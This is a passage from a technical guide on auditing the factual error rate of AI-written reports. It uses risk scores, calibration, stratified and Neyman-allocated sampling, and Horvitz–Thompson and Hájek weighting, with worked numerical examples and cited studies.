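| Share of samples that support the claim | Repeated samples | 5–10 more outputs | 0.67–0.79 | No support in Wikipedia |
| SpanUQ | Hidden states | Under 3% more time after training | 0.91–0.94 | Contradicted by at least half of the samples that take a position |
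| Asking the model itself | Its own answer | One or more short queries | 0.51–0.55 | Contradicted by at least half of the samples that take a position |

The newest models behind these figures, such as Gemini 2.5, Llama 4 and Qwen3, date from 2025, and the texts are mostly factual answers much shorter than a research report. A designer can use the figures to choose which signals to try, but should measure the AUROC again on the outputs to be checked.

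### Combining and calibrating

Logistic regression is a simple way to combine signals. It computes σ(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …), where the x's are the signals and the b's are weights fitted to segments that people have already checked. *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations* (Ji, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses it to combine semantic entropy with a measure of how much doubt an answer expresses in words. An answer is especially suspect if it sounds certain but the model's samples disagree. In eight of nine tests, the combination had a higher AUROC than the better single signal, by 0.005 to 0.045. The tests covered only short answers by models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

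The combined score may rank segments well and still be inaccurate as a probability. A score is calibrated if about 30% of the segments with scores near 0.3 are wrong, and likewise at every other level. Expected calibration error measures how far a score is from being calibrated. Segments are grouped into bins by score, and the error is the average gap between each bin's mean score and its actual error rate, with more weight given to bins with more segments.

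AUROC does not detect poor calibration because it depends only on the order of the scores. Bouchard and colleagues tested an extreme case, PageRank, which scores a claim by its place in a network of claims and the samples that support them. PageRank had the best AUROC in some of their tests, but its calibration error was always above 0.6. Its values add up to 1 across the whole network, so even a well-supported claim gets a tiny value. Almost every claim would look wrong if these values were read as the probability that a claim is right.

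SpanUQ has a calibration error of just 0.013 for Qwen3 14B, but this is again measured against disagreement among samples. To learn how often segments are actually wrong, a designer needs human verdicts on a random sample of segments. Temperature scaling, a common correction, converts each score p to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), and divides the result by a single fitted constant. Fitting an intercept as well can correct scores that are consistently too high or too low.

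A small sample cannot support much more than this. Only about 10 of 100 random checks of the example report would fall in the high-risk stratum. If the true error rate there is 40%, an estimate from 10 checks has a standard error of about 15 percentage points. Verdicts on earlier reports by the same system can enlarge the sample, but a new model may need a new correction. The SpanUQ probe for Qwen3 4B ranked whole answers about as well as the probes for the larger Qwen3 models, but its scores were about 0.2 too high.

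### What sampling needs from the score

For an estimate that uses only human verdicts, the score should predict how much the outcomes vary among similar segments. If a share p of them is wrong, the spread (standard deviation) is √(p(1 − p)). The human checks by Zhang and colleagues show how this differs from risk:

| Disagreement label | Claims checked | Share wrong | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 1,562 | 5.8% | 0.23 |
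| 0.2 to 0.4 | 122 | 36.1% | 0.48 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 66 | 47.0% | 0.50 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 81 | 72.8% | 0.45 |
| 0.8 and above | 169 | 87.6% | 0.33 |

Claims in the last row are the most likely to be wrong, but outcomes vary more within each of the three rows above it, so estimating the error rate precisely requires sampling those three rows at higher rates.

A score must be calibrated before it can be converted into a spread. Suppose the designer of the example check uses Neyman allocation to divide 100 checks among the strata in proportion to each stratum's size times its spread. The true error rates are unknown, so the designer computes the spreads from the scores. The table compares a calibrated score with an inflated one that ranks the strata in the same order.

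| Stratum | Claims | True share wrong | Calibrated score | Checks | Inflated score | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 100 | 40% | 0.40 | 22 | 0.999 | 1 |
| Medium risk | 300 | 10% | 0.10 | 40 | 0.90 | 23 |
| Low risk | 600 | 2% | 0.02 | 38 | 0.50 | 76 |

The calibrated and inflated scores both have an AUROC of 0.81. But the inflated score makes outcomes in the high-risk stratum look almost certain, so that stratum gets only one check although its outcomes vary the most. The estimated error rate has a standard error of 2.1 percentage points with the calibrated score, 2.6 with uniform checking and 5.3 with the inflated score, so here a poorly calibrated score gives a less precise estimate than no score. All three estimates are unbiased if the reviewer draws claims at random within each stratum and weights the strata by size.

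For a prediction-corrected estimator, however, human checks should go where the automatic predictions are likely to be furthest from the verdicts. If a verdict counts as 1 for wrong and 0 for right, the expected squared error of a prediction f is p(1 − p) + (p − f)². The first term is the variation that remains even if f is perfectly calibrated, and the second comes from poor calibration. In the medium-risk stratum, where p is 0.10, a prediction of 0.10 has an expected squared error of 0.09, while a prediction of 0.90 has an expected squared error of 0.73, about eight times as much.

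### Fitting only on flagged segments

Designers often have verdicts from past checks, but fitting the score to them is dangerous if reviewers checked only the segments that an earlier score had flagged. Suppose that score flagged only claims with numbers in them. The verdicts then contain no information about descriptions of method, so the fitted score for those descriptions is only a guess. If it is too low, nobody checks them in the next round either, and the new verdicts have the same gap.

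A score calibrated on the 100 verdicts from top-risk selection in the example would probably be much too high for the other 900 claims. Those verdicts also can't show how well the score ranks claims, because all 100 checked claims have the same score. The AUROC among them is therefore 0.5, and a designer might discard a score whose AUROC on the full report is 0.81.

To avoid these problems, the designer can include randomly chosen segments from every level of risk and apply Horvitz–Thompson weights to the verdicts when fitting or testing the score.

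## Sorting segments into risk groups and dividing the checks among them

Stratified sampling is a simple way to use a risk score without checking only the riskiest segments. The reviewer sorts the segments into risk groups, called strata, decides how many to check in each, and picks those at random. Setting these numbers in advance keeps the number of risky segments in the sample from varying by chance, which makes the estimated error rate more precise. Checking more segments in the strata where verdicts vary most can make it even more precise, but the reviewer has to guess which strata those are before seeing the verdicts.

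### Forming the strata

Every segment belongs to exactly one stratum, and the reviewer needs to know each stratum's size. Reviewers can define the strata by anything known about every segment before checking begins, such as its risk score, the type of claim or the agent that wrote it. Mozer, Pashley and Miratrix (2026), in *Stratified Sampling for Model-Assisted Estimation with Surrogate Outcomes*, studied collections of essays and other texts in which a model scores every text and people score only some. Their strata may depend on the model's scores but not on the human scores. Redrawing the strata after seeing the verdicts, for example to isolate a cluster of errors, could bias the estimate.

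The usual method is to rank the segments by score and cut the ranking into bins of equal size. If the output has natural groups, such as chapters or claim types, the reviewer can do this within each group.

Good strata group segments that are about equally likely to be wrong. In the report of 1,000 claims, the verdict on a randomly chosen claim has a variance of 0.082 × 0.918, or 0.0753. Of this, 0.0628 is variation within the three strata and 0.0125 comes from the differences between their error rates. If each stratum gets checks in proportion to its size, the 0.0125 no longer contributes to the estimate's variance, which falls by 17%. If all the strata had the same error rate, stratifying this way would not reduce the variance.

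Mozer and colleagues show that strata for a prediction-corrected estimator should instead differ in the average gap between prediction and human verdict. For example, if an automatic grader is too harsh on descriptions of method and too lenient on numbers, separating the two helps even if both types of segment are wrong equally often.

Using more strata makes each one more uniform but leaves fewer checks for each. A stratum needs at least one check to be represented in the estimate and at least two to measure its spread. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from HelpSteer3, a collection of human preferences between pairs of AI answers in four task groups. Ten bins per group made 40 strata, and with a budget of 100 human labels, 30 of the strata got only two labels each. Five bins per group gave a more accurate estimate. Liu, Zou and colleagues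 suggest five to ten bins, and fewer for small budgets.

### The stratified mean

To estimate the overall error rate, the reviewer takes the share of wrong segments among those checked in each stratum and averages these shares, weighting each by the stratum's part of the whole output:

estimate = Σ (N_h / N) × p̂_h

Here N is the total number of segments, N_h is the number in stratum h, n_h is the number checked in that stratum, and p̂_h is the share of those checked that were found wrong. This is the stratified mean, which equals the Horvitz–Thompson estimate for this kind of sample because each checked segment in stratum h represents N_h / n_h segments.

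Suppose the reviewer of the example report makes 22 checks in the high-risk stratum, 40 in the medium and 38 in the low, and finds 9, 4 and 1 errors. The estimated error rate is 0.1 × 9/22 + 0.3 × 4/40 + 0.6 × 1/38, or 8.7%. The unweighted rate, 14 errors in 100 checks, would be much too high because 22% of the checks are in the high-risk stratum, which contains only 10% of the segments. One more error would raise the estimate most in the low-risk stratum, by 1.6 percentage points, compared with less than half a point in the high-risk stratum.

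If the reviewer fixes the numbers of checks in advance and draws at random within each stratum, the stratified mean is unbiased. Its variance is

Σ (N_h / N)² × (1 − n_h / N_h) × S_h² / n_h

where S_h is the spread of verdicts in the stratum and 1 − n_h / N_h is the finite-population correction.

### Dividing the checks

Proportional allocation gives each stratum the same share of the checks as it has of the segments, so the example report gets 10, 30 and 60. Whether other numbers would do better depends on how much one more check in each stratum is worth. As Morikawa, Pervin and Kim (2026), in *TS-Neyman*, point out, raising n_h by one lowers the variance by exactly

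N_h² S_h² / (N² × n_h × (n_h + 1))

With proportional allocation, one more check reduces the variance by 0.22 squared percentage points in the high-risk stratum, 0.09 in the medium and 0.02 in the low. The reviewer should therefore move checks from the low-risk stratum to the others until the three reductions are about equal. Since n_h × (n_h + 1) is close to n_h², the reductions are about equal when N_h S_h / n_h is the same in every stratum, so n_h must be proportional to N_h S_h. This is Neyman allocation, after Jerzy Neyman, who published on it in 1934.

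In the example, N_h S_h is 49 for the high-risk stratum, 90 for the medium and 84 for the low. Dividing 100 checks in these proportions gives 22, 40 and 38, the same allocation as the calibrated score gave earlier. One more check in any stratum would then reduce the variance by about 0.05. The reviewer can also assign checks one at a time, each to the stratum where it reduces the variance most. Morikawa and colleagues show that this gives the best whole-number allocation at every budget. The same procedure, called the Huntington–Hill method, divides seats in the US House of Representatives among the states.

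| Method | High | Medium | Low | Standard error (points) | Same, without finite-population correction | Errors found on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, no strata | about 10 | about 30 | about 60 | 2.6 | 2.7 | 8.2 |
| Proportional allocation | 10 | 30 | 60 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 8.2 |
| Neyman allocation | 22 | 40 | 38 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 13.6 |

To match the precision of 100 uniform checks, the reviewer would need about 85 with proportional allocation and 67 with Neyman allocation.

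The low-risk stratum gets 38 of the 100 checks, even though only 2% of its claims are wrong, because it is six times as large as the high-risk stratum and its spread is only 3.5 times smaller, despite an error rate 20 times lower. There is a 46% chance that all 38 claims turn out to be right, but moving 30 of these checks to the high-risk stratum would raise the standard error from 2.1 to 3.3 points, which is worse than ignoring the risk score.

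### When some checks take longer

Risky claims often take longer to check. Suppose a check takes nine minutes in the high-risk stratum, four in the medium and one in the low. The reviewer should now compare how much variance each stratum's next check removes per minute. If a check in stratum h costs c_h, these values are equal when

n_h is proportional to N_h S_h / √c_h

as Morikawa and colleagues note. A stratum whose checks cost nine times as much therefore gets a third as many as it otherwise would, relative to the others.

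The 100 checks under Neyman allocation would take 22 × 9 + 40 × 4 + 38 × 1 = 396 minutes. For the same total time, the formula that accounts for checking time gives about 16, 43 and 81 checks. These would take 397 minutes, so the reviewer drops one low-risk check. The standard error falls from 2.1 to 1.9 points, or from 2.2 to 2.1 without the finite-population correction.

Proportional allocation does just as well here. In 396 minutes, the reviewer could make about 15, 44 and 88 checks, also with a standard error of 1.9. Risky claims take longer to check, which almost exactly cancels the benefit of checking more of them. The close match is a coincidence of the numbers chosen, but the best allocation does move towards proportional shares when risky segments take longer to check. A team that has not timed its checks may therefore overestimate how much it would gain from an unequal allocation.

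### How much is left for a correction

Automatic scores can also improve the estimate after the checks are done. In *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*, Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024) used them to form strata, divide the human ratings among the strata, and correct the estimate within each stratum. They proved that with proportional allocation and large samples, adding strata to a prediction-corrected estimate never increases its variance, and lowers it if the average human rating or the average prediction differs between strata.

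One test estimated how often summaries were fully supported by their source document. With ten strata and 300 human ratings, the method was about as precise as a simple random sample of 600 ratings. But the test compared it with plain sampling and with an unstratified correction, so the result does not show how much stratification alone would have improved precision.

Liu and colleagues measured these gains separately on four datasets in which people had already judged every item. Three contained human preferences between AI answers: AlpacaFarm with 648 pairs, Chatbot Arena with 2,870 and HelpSteer3 with 2,017. Two language models, from the Mistral and Qwen families, predicted these preferences. The fourth dataset, AttributedQA, contained 1,000 answers from each of 19 question-answering systems. Each answer had a human judgment and an automatic score for whether the cited evidence supported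 it.

The team hid the human judgments, revealed the quarter that each method selected, and compared the method's estimate with the true average. It repeated this thousands of times for each of 27 combinations of data and judge, eight on preferences and 19 on AttributedQA. It scored the methods by mean squared error, the average squared difference between estimate and truth, which equals the variance when an estimate is unbiased. The baseline was the stratified mean with ten score bins per group and proportional allocation.

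Stratification alone reduced error substantially. Without score bins, the mean squared error was 7% to 62% higher on the preference data, and more than twice as high for over half of the AttributedQA systems. Randomly shuffling the scores eliminated the gain, which shows that it came from the information in the scores.

Liu and colleagues tested a correction that added little to stratification. It adjusts each stratum's average when the checked items happen to have higher or lower scores than the stratum as a whole. The adjustment equals the difference in average score multiplied by a coefficient. To find the most this could achieve, the team calculated the best fixed coefficient for each stratum from all the human judgments, including those a real reviewer would never see. Even these coefficients lowered the mean squared error by only 1.00–5.27%. Coefficients fitted to the requested judgments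 did worse and often slightly increased the error. Without score bins, the same kind of correction had lowered the error by 5% to 38% on the preference data, so strata and corrections draw on largely the same information.

The report of 1,000 claims is an extreme case because all claims in a stratum share one score. After stratification, no differences in score remain to correct for. A formula in Kim's *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) leads to the same result from the other direction. It gives the number of human reviews needed when a model rates all N items and a prediction-corrected estimator combines both kinds of rating. Solved for that number, it reads

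n = N(1 − R²) / (N/m − R²)

Here m is the number of randomly chosen human reviews needed without the model, and R² is the squared correlation between human ratings and the model's predictions. If m is 200 and R² is 0.7, a model that rates 2,000 items reduces the human reviews needed to 65. That number can't fall below m(1 − R²), which is 60 here, however many items the model rates.

In the example report, 0.0125 of the total variance of 0.0753 lies between the strata, so R² is 0.17. The formula gives 85 checks to match 100 uniform ones, the same number as stratified sampling with proportional allocation. A risk score with an AUROC of 0.81 saves just 15 checks in 100 when the reviewer uses it only to form strata or only to correct the estimate. The score ranks claims well but doesn't predict most of the variation in verdicts.

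### Guessing the spreads from the score

Neyman allocation can save more than this, but it requires the spreads, which nobody knows before checking.

Dividing the checks unevenly saves more when the strata differ more. Kim compared a single review rate with separate rates for two groups of items. Separate rates saved up to 12.9% of the human reviews when the model predicted well in one group and poorly in the other (R² of 0.8 and 0.1), but barely 2% when the R² values were 0.6 and 0.3. Neyman allocation saves more in the example report, cutting the checks from 85 to 67, because the spreads there differ by a factor of 3.5, while the spreads of the prediction errors in Kim's more extreme case differ by a factor of only about two.

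The easiest guess comes from the score itself, as in the earlier comparison of a calibrated and an inflated score. Fisch and colleagues used a similar rule, based on the automatic rater's confidence. On three real datasets, it gave narrower confidence intervals than proportional allocation, though the difference was small on two of them.

In the larger comparison by Liu and colleagues, such score-based allocation sometimes helped and sometimes hurt. It reduced the mean squared error for 13 of the 19 AttributedQA systems, but the changes ranged from a 49.5% reduction to a 71.7% increase. On HelpSteer3 it reduced the error by 3% or 7%, depending on the judge. On AlpacaFarm and Chatbot Arena it made almost no difference or slightly increased the error. Even the best possible allocation would have gained no more than 3.3% there, so proportional allocation was already close to optimal.

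The two most extreme cases show that the rule depends on how well the scores predict the spread in human judgments. For the system RTR-2, the human judgments within each of the five lowest-scoring strata were all the same. Checks there revealed almost nothing, and the rule rightly moved them elsewhere. For another system, the answers in the highest-scoring stratum had scores close to 1, which implies hardly any spread, but people judged only 77% of them to be supported. The rule cut that stratum's share of the 250 checks from 25 to five, even though checks were needed there.

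Overconfident scores cause this kind of failure. The mean squared error rose in 26 of the 27 combinations when Liu and colleagues made the judges' probabilities more extreme, and fell in 20 when they made them less extreme. Less extreme probabilities make the spreads look more alike, which usually moves the allocation towards proportional shares.

A reviewer can get similar protection by shrinkage, which here means averaging the calculated allocation with the proportional one. An equal average gives the example report 16, 35 and 49 checks and raises the standard error only slightly, from 2.1 to 2.2 points. For the inflated score described earlier, averaging gives about 6, 26 and 68 checks and lowers the standard error from 5.3 to 2.8 points, which is still worse than proportional allocation.

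### Pilots and adaptive rules

A reviewer who distrusts the scores can estimate the spreads with a pilot, a first round of checks that guides how to divide the rest. But errors are rare and pilots are small, so a pilot can miss the errors in a stratum. If the reviewer of the example report uses 20 of the 100 checks for a pilot, with 2, 6 and 12 in the three strata, there is a 78% chance that the 12 low-risk claims are all correct. The estimated spread in that stratum would then be zero, and a rule that relies only on this estimate would send no more checks there. In about 95% of pilots of this size, at least one stratum has an estimated spread of zero because all its verdicts agree.

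Using the pilot verdicts again in the final estimate makes the estimated error rate too low on average. If the pilot happens to miss the errors in a stratum, that stratum gets few further checks and its estimate stays too low. If the pilot happens to find unusually many errors, the stratum gets many further checks, which pull its estimate back towards the truth. High estimates are therefore corrected more than low ones.

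Liu and colleagues tested pilots that used a fifth of the budget, or more if needed to give every stratum two labels. When they averaged all the labels in each stratum, the estimates for AttributedQA systems were biased by up to 1.83 percentage points. They could avoid this bias by counting each pilot label only for its own item and estimating the rest of the stratum from the later labels, but this method wastes much of the pilot's information. It raised the mean squared error by about 19% even with proportional allocation throughout, and with allocations learned from the pilot it did worse than the one-stage baseline for all 19 systems.

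With simple averaging, the learned allocations had a lower mean squared error than the baseline for 14 of the 19 systems, but score-based allocation, which ignores the pilot's verdicts, had a lower error than they did for all 19. Shrinking the learned allocations toward the score-based ones, by mixing the two equally, gave a lower error than score-based allocation alone for 17 of the 19 systems, with a median reduction of 7%. On the preference data, the same mix helped in only one of eight cases.

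Morikawa and colleagues avoid a separate pilot by updating the allocation after every check. Their method, TS-Neyman, starts with at least two checks in each stratum. It then keeps a range of plausible values for each stratum's variance, which is wide after a few checks and narrows as more come in. Before each new check, it draws one value at random from each range, calculates how much the next check in each stratum would reduce the variance of the overall estimate if that value were correct, and chooses the stratum with the largest reduction. A stratum without errors so far still has a wide range, so the method occasionally draws a high value and checks that stratum again. This approach is called Thompson sampling, after a 1933 paper by William Thompson.

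The researchers tested it on simulated data resembling a model evaluation, with five strata whose error rates ran from 2% to 35%. They compared each method's mean squared error with that of Neyman allocation based on the true spreads, at budgets from 100 to 2,000 checks. They also used real data from a text classifier's errors on online comments, grouping the comments into five strata of equal size by the classifier's confidence. A value of 1 in the table means a method did as well as if it had known the true spreads.

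| Method | Simulated errors | Online comments |
|---|---|---|
| TS-Neyman | 0.99–1.14 | 0.90–1.08 |
| Same number of checks in every stratum | 1.36–1.49 | 1.01–1.21 |
| Small pilot, estimated spreads taken at face value | 3.8–37.9 | 1.3–15.7 |
| Updating after each check, estimated spreads taken at face value | 4.7–78.8 | 1.8–33.6 |

Values slightly below 1 are due to chance in the simulations. The methods that trusted early estimates did worse relative to the ideal as the budget grew. With 2,000 checks on the comments data, the ideal allocation put 703 in the least confident stratum and TS-Neyman put 695 there. The rule that took its estimates at face value when updating put 1,506 there.

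In some other simulations, raising the initial number of checks from two to five per stratum made the face-value rule work almost perfectly. But the outcomes in those simulations varied continuously. When verdicts are only right or wrong and the error rate is 2%, five checks find no error 90% of the time.

The strata in the comments data were equal in size, so giving each the same number of checks was also proportional allocation. TS-Neyman's mean squared error was about 7–14% lower than under this allocation, a modest gain for a method that needs each verdict before it can choose the next segment. A single reviewer with suitable software could work this way, but a team that sends batches of claims to outside experts could not. The proofs that TS-Neyman approaches the ideal allocation apply only in the long run, and the researchers warn that very small initial samples or delayed verdicts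 can distort its early choices.

More elaborate methods give each segment its own probability of being selected for checking. Liu and colleagues tested two of them on AttributedQA: active statistical inference, from Zrnic and Candès, and its robust version, which mixes in uniform sampling. The original method had a lower mean squared error than the proportional stratified mean for seven of the 19 systems, and the robust version did for four. Yet the robust version beat uniform sampling within its own procedure for 18 of the 19, so a comparison with uniform sampling alone would have made it look much better.

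### Comparing systems and reporting intervals

Estimating each system's error rate more precisely does not guarantee a better choice between systems. With 250 labels for each of the 19 AttributedQA systems, Liu and colleagues found that score-based allocation made most of the individual estimates more precise, but it led to the right choice of best system in 97.2% of trials, compared with 99.1% for proportional allocation. With 100 labels, it led to the wrong choice in 14.2% of trials, compared with 10.1% for proportional allocation.

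One reason is that the best system was among those with the worst results under score-based allocation, which raised the mean squared error of its estimate by about half. More accurate estimates for a dozen weaker systems can't make up for this when the goal is to identify the best one. Identifying it correctly also depends on whether the estimates for different systems err in the same direction. If they do, part of the error cancels when the reviewer subtracts one estimate from another, and changing the allocation can weaken this effect.

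Learned allocations can also make confidence intervals less reliable. A 95% interval should contain the true value in 95% of repeated samples. The usual intervals did so in only 88.1–93.5% of samples for the mix of learned and score-based allocations, which had produced the best estimates on most AttributedQA systems. For purely learned allocations, coverage fell as low as 75.2%. For score-based allocation, which was fixed before any labels came in, it stayed between 93.8% and 95.1%.

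Bias explains only part of this. When Liu and colleagues combined the pilot and later labels in a way that made both the estimate and its estimated variance unbiased, the intervals still contained the true value in only 85.0–93.0% of samples. The variance estimates were right on average because a few very large ones balanced many that were too small, so typical intervals were too narrow. Small strata can cause the same problem without a pilot. With 100 labels, the intervals for one system under score-based allocation contained the true value only 85.5% of the time.

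### When to start with proportional allocation

Proportional allocation is the safer start when a team has no human verdicts on similar outputs. It requires no pilot and no guess about the spreads, so an overconfident risk score cannot reduce the checks in a stratum that needs them. Liu and colleagues recommend starting with it in this situation, with strata and numbers of checks fixed in advance. Under proportional allocation, every segment has about the same inclusion probability, so the unweighted share of errors among the checked segments is close to the stratified mean. This makes the result easier to explain and to calculate correctly.

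The case for unequal allocation is stronger if past checks show large and stable differences in spread between groups. Those checks should come from the same system and use the same risk score and the same rules for what counts as wrong. The team can replay them by hiding the old verdicts, drawing many samples under each allocation with the planned budget, and seeing which allocation's estimates come closest to the true value. If the team wants to compare systems or report intervals, it should also test how well each allocation works for those purposes. An allocation halfway between Neyman and proportional is a reasonable candidate, since in the example it keeps about three-quarters of the gain in standard error and limits the damage from a bad guess about the spreads.

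The case for proportional allocation is also stronger when the budget is small. On HelpSteer3, the 7% gain from score-based allocation shrank to less than 3% when Liu and colleagues labelled 5% of the items instead of 25%.

Proportional allocation finds no more errors than uniform checking. A team that also needs to repair the output could spend part of its time on a proportional sample for the estimate and the rest on the highest-risk claims outside that sample. If it leaves the verdicts from the extra checks out of the stratified mean, the estimate of the original error rate stays unbiased.

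## Selecting by risk and correcting the error rate with weights

Stratified sampling gives every segment in a stratum the same chance of being checked. With a risk score that takes many values, the reviewer can instead give each segment its own inclusion probability, such as 0.31 for one claim and 0.05 for another. Risky segments are then over-represented among the checks, but because the inclusion probabilities are known, weighting can correct the estimated error rate.

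The simplest way to draw such a sample is Poisson sampling. A program generates a separate random number between 0 and 1 for each segment and selects the segment if the number is below the segment's inclusion probability. In the report of 1,000 claims, the Neyman allocation of 22, 40 and 38 checks corresponds to probabilities of 0.22, 0.133 and 0.063 in the three strata. Poisson sampling with these probabilities selects 100 claims on average, and usually between 81 and 119.

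A reviewer who needs exactly 100 claims can use systematic sampling. The program puts the claims in random order along a line, giving each a length equal to its inclusion probability, so the line's total length is 100. It picks a random starting point between 0 and 1, then selects the claims at that point and at every 1-unit interval after it.

### Why the weights work

Let y be 1 for a wrong segment and 0 for a right one, and let π be the segment's inclusion probability. Horvitz and Thompson estimate the total number of wrong segments by

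total = Σ y_i / π_i, summed over the checked segments

Over many repeated draws, segment i appears in a fraction π_i of the samples and contributes y_i / π_i each time it appears. Its average contribution over all draws is therefore π_i × y_i / π_i = y_i. Summing these averages over all N segments gives the true number of wrong segments, and dividing by N gives the error rate.

The two π's cancel only if the formula uses the same probability as the draw, so the reviewer has to know that probability. It also has to be above zero for every segment, because a segment that can never be sampled contributes nothing to the estimate even if it is wrong. Beyond these two conditions, the argument doesn't depend on where the errors are, so the risk score need not be accurate. The inflated score described earlier raised the standard error to 5.3 points but did not bias the estimate. The segments need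 not be drawn independently either. *Evaluating Binary Outcome Classifiers Estimated from Survey Data* (2023) notes that Horvitz and Thompson's proof holds for any sampling design.

Suppose again that the 22, 40 and 38 checks find 9, 4 and 1 errors.

| Stratum | Inclusion probability | Claims each check stands for | Errors found | Estimated errors | True errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 0.220 | 4.5 | 9 | 40.9 | 40 |
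| Medium risk | 0.133 | 7.5 | 4 | 30.0 | 30 |
| Low risk | 0.063 | 15.8 | 1 | 15.8 | 12 |
| Whole report | | | 14 | 86.7 | 82 |

Dividing 86.7 by 1,000 gives 8.7%, the same as the stratified mean. Most of the difference from the true rate of 8.2% comes from the low-risk stratum, where the estimated number of errors can only be a multiple of 15.8.

With Poisson sampling, the variance of the estimated total is

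Σ (1/π_i − 1) × y_i², summed over all segments

Only wrong segments add to the variance, and they add more when they were less likely to be selected. The 12 low-risk errors therefore contribute more variance than the 40 high-risk ones. The standard error of the error rate is 2.3 points, compared with 2.1 when the reviewer fixes the number of checks in each stratum. Other designs need a longer formula that includes the chance of selecting each pair of segments together.

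The reviewer doesn't know y for the unchecked segments, but can estimate the variance from the checked ones by weighting by 1/π_i again and summing (1 − π_i) × y_i² / π_i². For the 14 errors above, the estimated standard error is 2.4 points.

### Dividing by the sum of the weights

Poisson sampling can produce impossible estimates. Suppose it selects 20 high-risk, 36 medium-risk and 46 low-risk claims from a report of 1,000 claims, and 8, 4 and 1 of them, respectively, are wrong. The estimate of 82 wrong claims is plausible, but the estimate of 1,005 right claims is more than the report contains. This happens because the weights of the checked claims add up to 1,087 instead of 1,000.

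The Hájek estimator, named after the statistician Jaroslav Hájek, divides by the sum of the weights instead of by N:

error rate = (Σ y_i / π_i) / (Σ 1 / π_i), both summed over the checked segments

In this draw it gives 7.6% wrong and 92.4% right, which add up to 100%. It is a weighted average, and *Worth Weighting?* (2017) suggests that most researchers who use survey weights already calculate it. It also works when N is unknown.

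*From Thomas Bayes to Big Data* (2025) points out that the division makes an unbiased estimator slightly biased, though the bias vanishes in large samples. Yue and Vance's *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) gives an upper limit for the bias, which is the estimator's standard error times the relative standard error of the denominator. For the example report, that limit is 2.2 points times 10.6%, or about 0.23 points. An approximation puts the actual bias at 0.04 points, which is negligible compared with the standard error.

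Whether the division improves precision depends on what the reviewer estimates. It lowers the standard error from 10.3 to 2.2 points for the share of right claims, but only from 2.3 to 2.2 for the share of wrong claims. Datta and Polson (2026), in *Inverse Probability Weighting*, list three conditions that favour Hájek's version: outcomes that are nearly all alike, a sample size that varies, and large outcomes that go with small inclusion probabilities. The share of right claims meets all three here, because most claims are right, the number checked varies, and the right claims are mostly in the low-risk stratum, where few are checked. *Optimal Control Variates for Survey Sampling and Causal Inference* (2026) warns that the improvement is not guaranteed. If the number of checks in each stratum is fixed, the weights always add up to N and the two estimators agree.

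### Basu's elephant

The best-known objection to weighting is the circus story in Basu (1971), *The Circus Example*. A circus owner wants the total weight of his 50 elephants but can weigh only one. Records show that an elephant named Sambo was of average weight three years ago, so the owner plans to weigh Sambo and multiply the result by 50. The circus statistician insists on a random draw, and they agree to select Sambo with probability 99/100 and each of the other 49 elephants with probability 1/4,900.

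Suppose Sambo weighs 4 tonnes and the whole herd weighs 200. If the draw selects Sambo, the Horvitz–Thompson estimate of the herd's weight is 4 × 100/99, or 4.04 tonnes. If it selects Jumbo, who weighs 6 tonnes, the estimate is 6 × 4,900, or 29,400 tonnes. The estimator is unbiased because the rare huge overestimates balance the usual underestimate. But *Basu on Survey Sampling* (2011) notes that the estimate is far from the truth "in every possible sample".

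One reply is that the sampling plan was at fault. The Horvitz–Thompson estimator is precise when y/π is about the same for every unit, but here the selection probabilities were almost unrelated to weight. If each elephant's probability had been proportional to its old weight, every possible draw would have given a sensible estimate. For example, if the selected elephant had grown by 5%, the estimate would have been 5% above the herd's old total.

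Hájek replied by keeping the plan and changing the estimator. Dividing by the sum of the sampling weights makes the estimate 50 times the selected elephant's weight, which is 200 tonnes for Sambo and 300 for Jumbo. Datta and Polson also give the version Hájek proposed for when related information, such as the elephants' old weights, is available. It multiplies the herd's old total by the ratio of the selected elephant's new weight to its old one, so Jumbo's size no longer distorts the result.

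These replies solve the problem in the circus example, but Basu was right that unbiasedness alone is a weak guarantee. A reviewer who trusts the risk score too much can make the circus statistician's mistake and give some claims a very small chance of selection. If a claim with an inclusion probability of 1/500 is selected and turns out to be wrong, it adds 500 errors to the estimated total, which raises the estimated error rate of a 1,000-claim report by 50 percentage points. A minimum chance of selection for every segment prevents weights this large.

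### Claims inside documents

Teams that produce many reports often sample in two stages, first choosing reports and then claims within them. A claim's inclusion probability is then the probability of choosing its report times the probability of choosing the claim once its report has been chosen. If a team draws 20 of 200 reports at random and checks their high-risk claims with probability 0.22, each such claim has an overall probability of 0.1 × 0.22 = 0.022, and each one checked counts as about 45 claims. Weighting by the second stage alone would treat the 20 reports as the whole collection.

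The team can also choose the first-stage probabilities so that every claim has the same chance of being checked, and therefore the same weight. Suppose the 200 reports contain 100,000 claims. The team selects 20 reports with probabilities proportional to their length and checks five random claims in each. A report with 1,000 claims has a 0.2 probability of being selected, and if it is, each of its claims has a 5/1,000 probability of being checked. The overall probability for each claim is therefore 0.2 × 5/1,000 = 0.001. For a report with 500 claims, it is 0.1 × 5/500, which is also 0.001.

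A two-stage sample usually gives a less precise estimate than the same number of checks spread over all the reports, because claims in one report often share sources and tend to be wrong together. The Hájek estimator is convenient here because the team doesn't need to split the other 180 reports into claims and count them.

### Correcting predictions

The Horvitz–Thompson estimator makes no use of the risk scores once the draw is over. A prediction-corrected estimator uses them again. With f_i as the automatic prediction for segment i, such as its calibrated risk score, the estimated error rate is

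(1/N) × Σ f_i, summed over all segments, plus (1/N) × Σ (y_i − f_i) / π_i, summed over the checked segments

The first part is what the error rate would be if the predictions were right on average. The second part estimates how far off they are on average, using the same weights as before, so the whole estimate is unbiased however bad the predictions are.

In the sample with 9, 4 and 1 errors, the calibrated scores predict an error rate of 8.2%. The checks find slightly more errors than predicted, so the correction adds 0.5 percentage points, giving 8.7%. The inflated scores predict 67.0%, and the correction subtracts 58.3 points, also giving 8.7%. The results match exactly because all claims in a stratum have the same score and the number of checks in each stratum is fixed. With Poisson sampling, the estimate from inflated scores would still be unbiased but very noisy.

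Zrnic and Candès treat the segments as a random draw from a larger population. In that case the variance is

(1/N) × (Var(y) + E[(y − f)² × (1/π − 1)])

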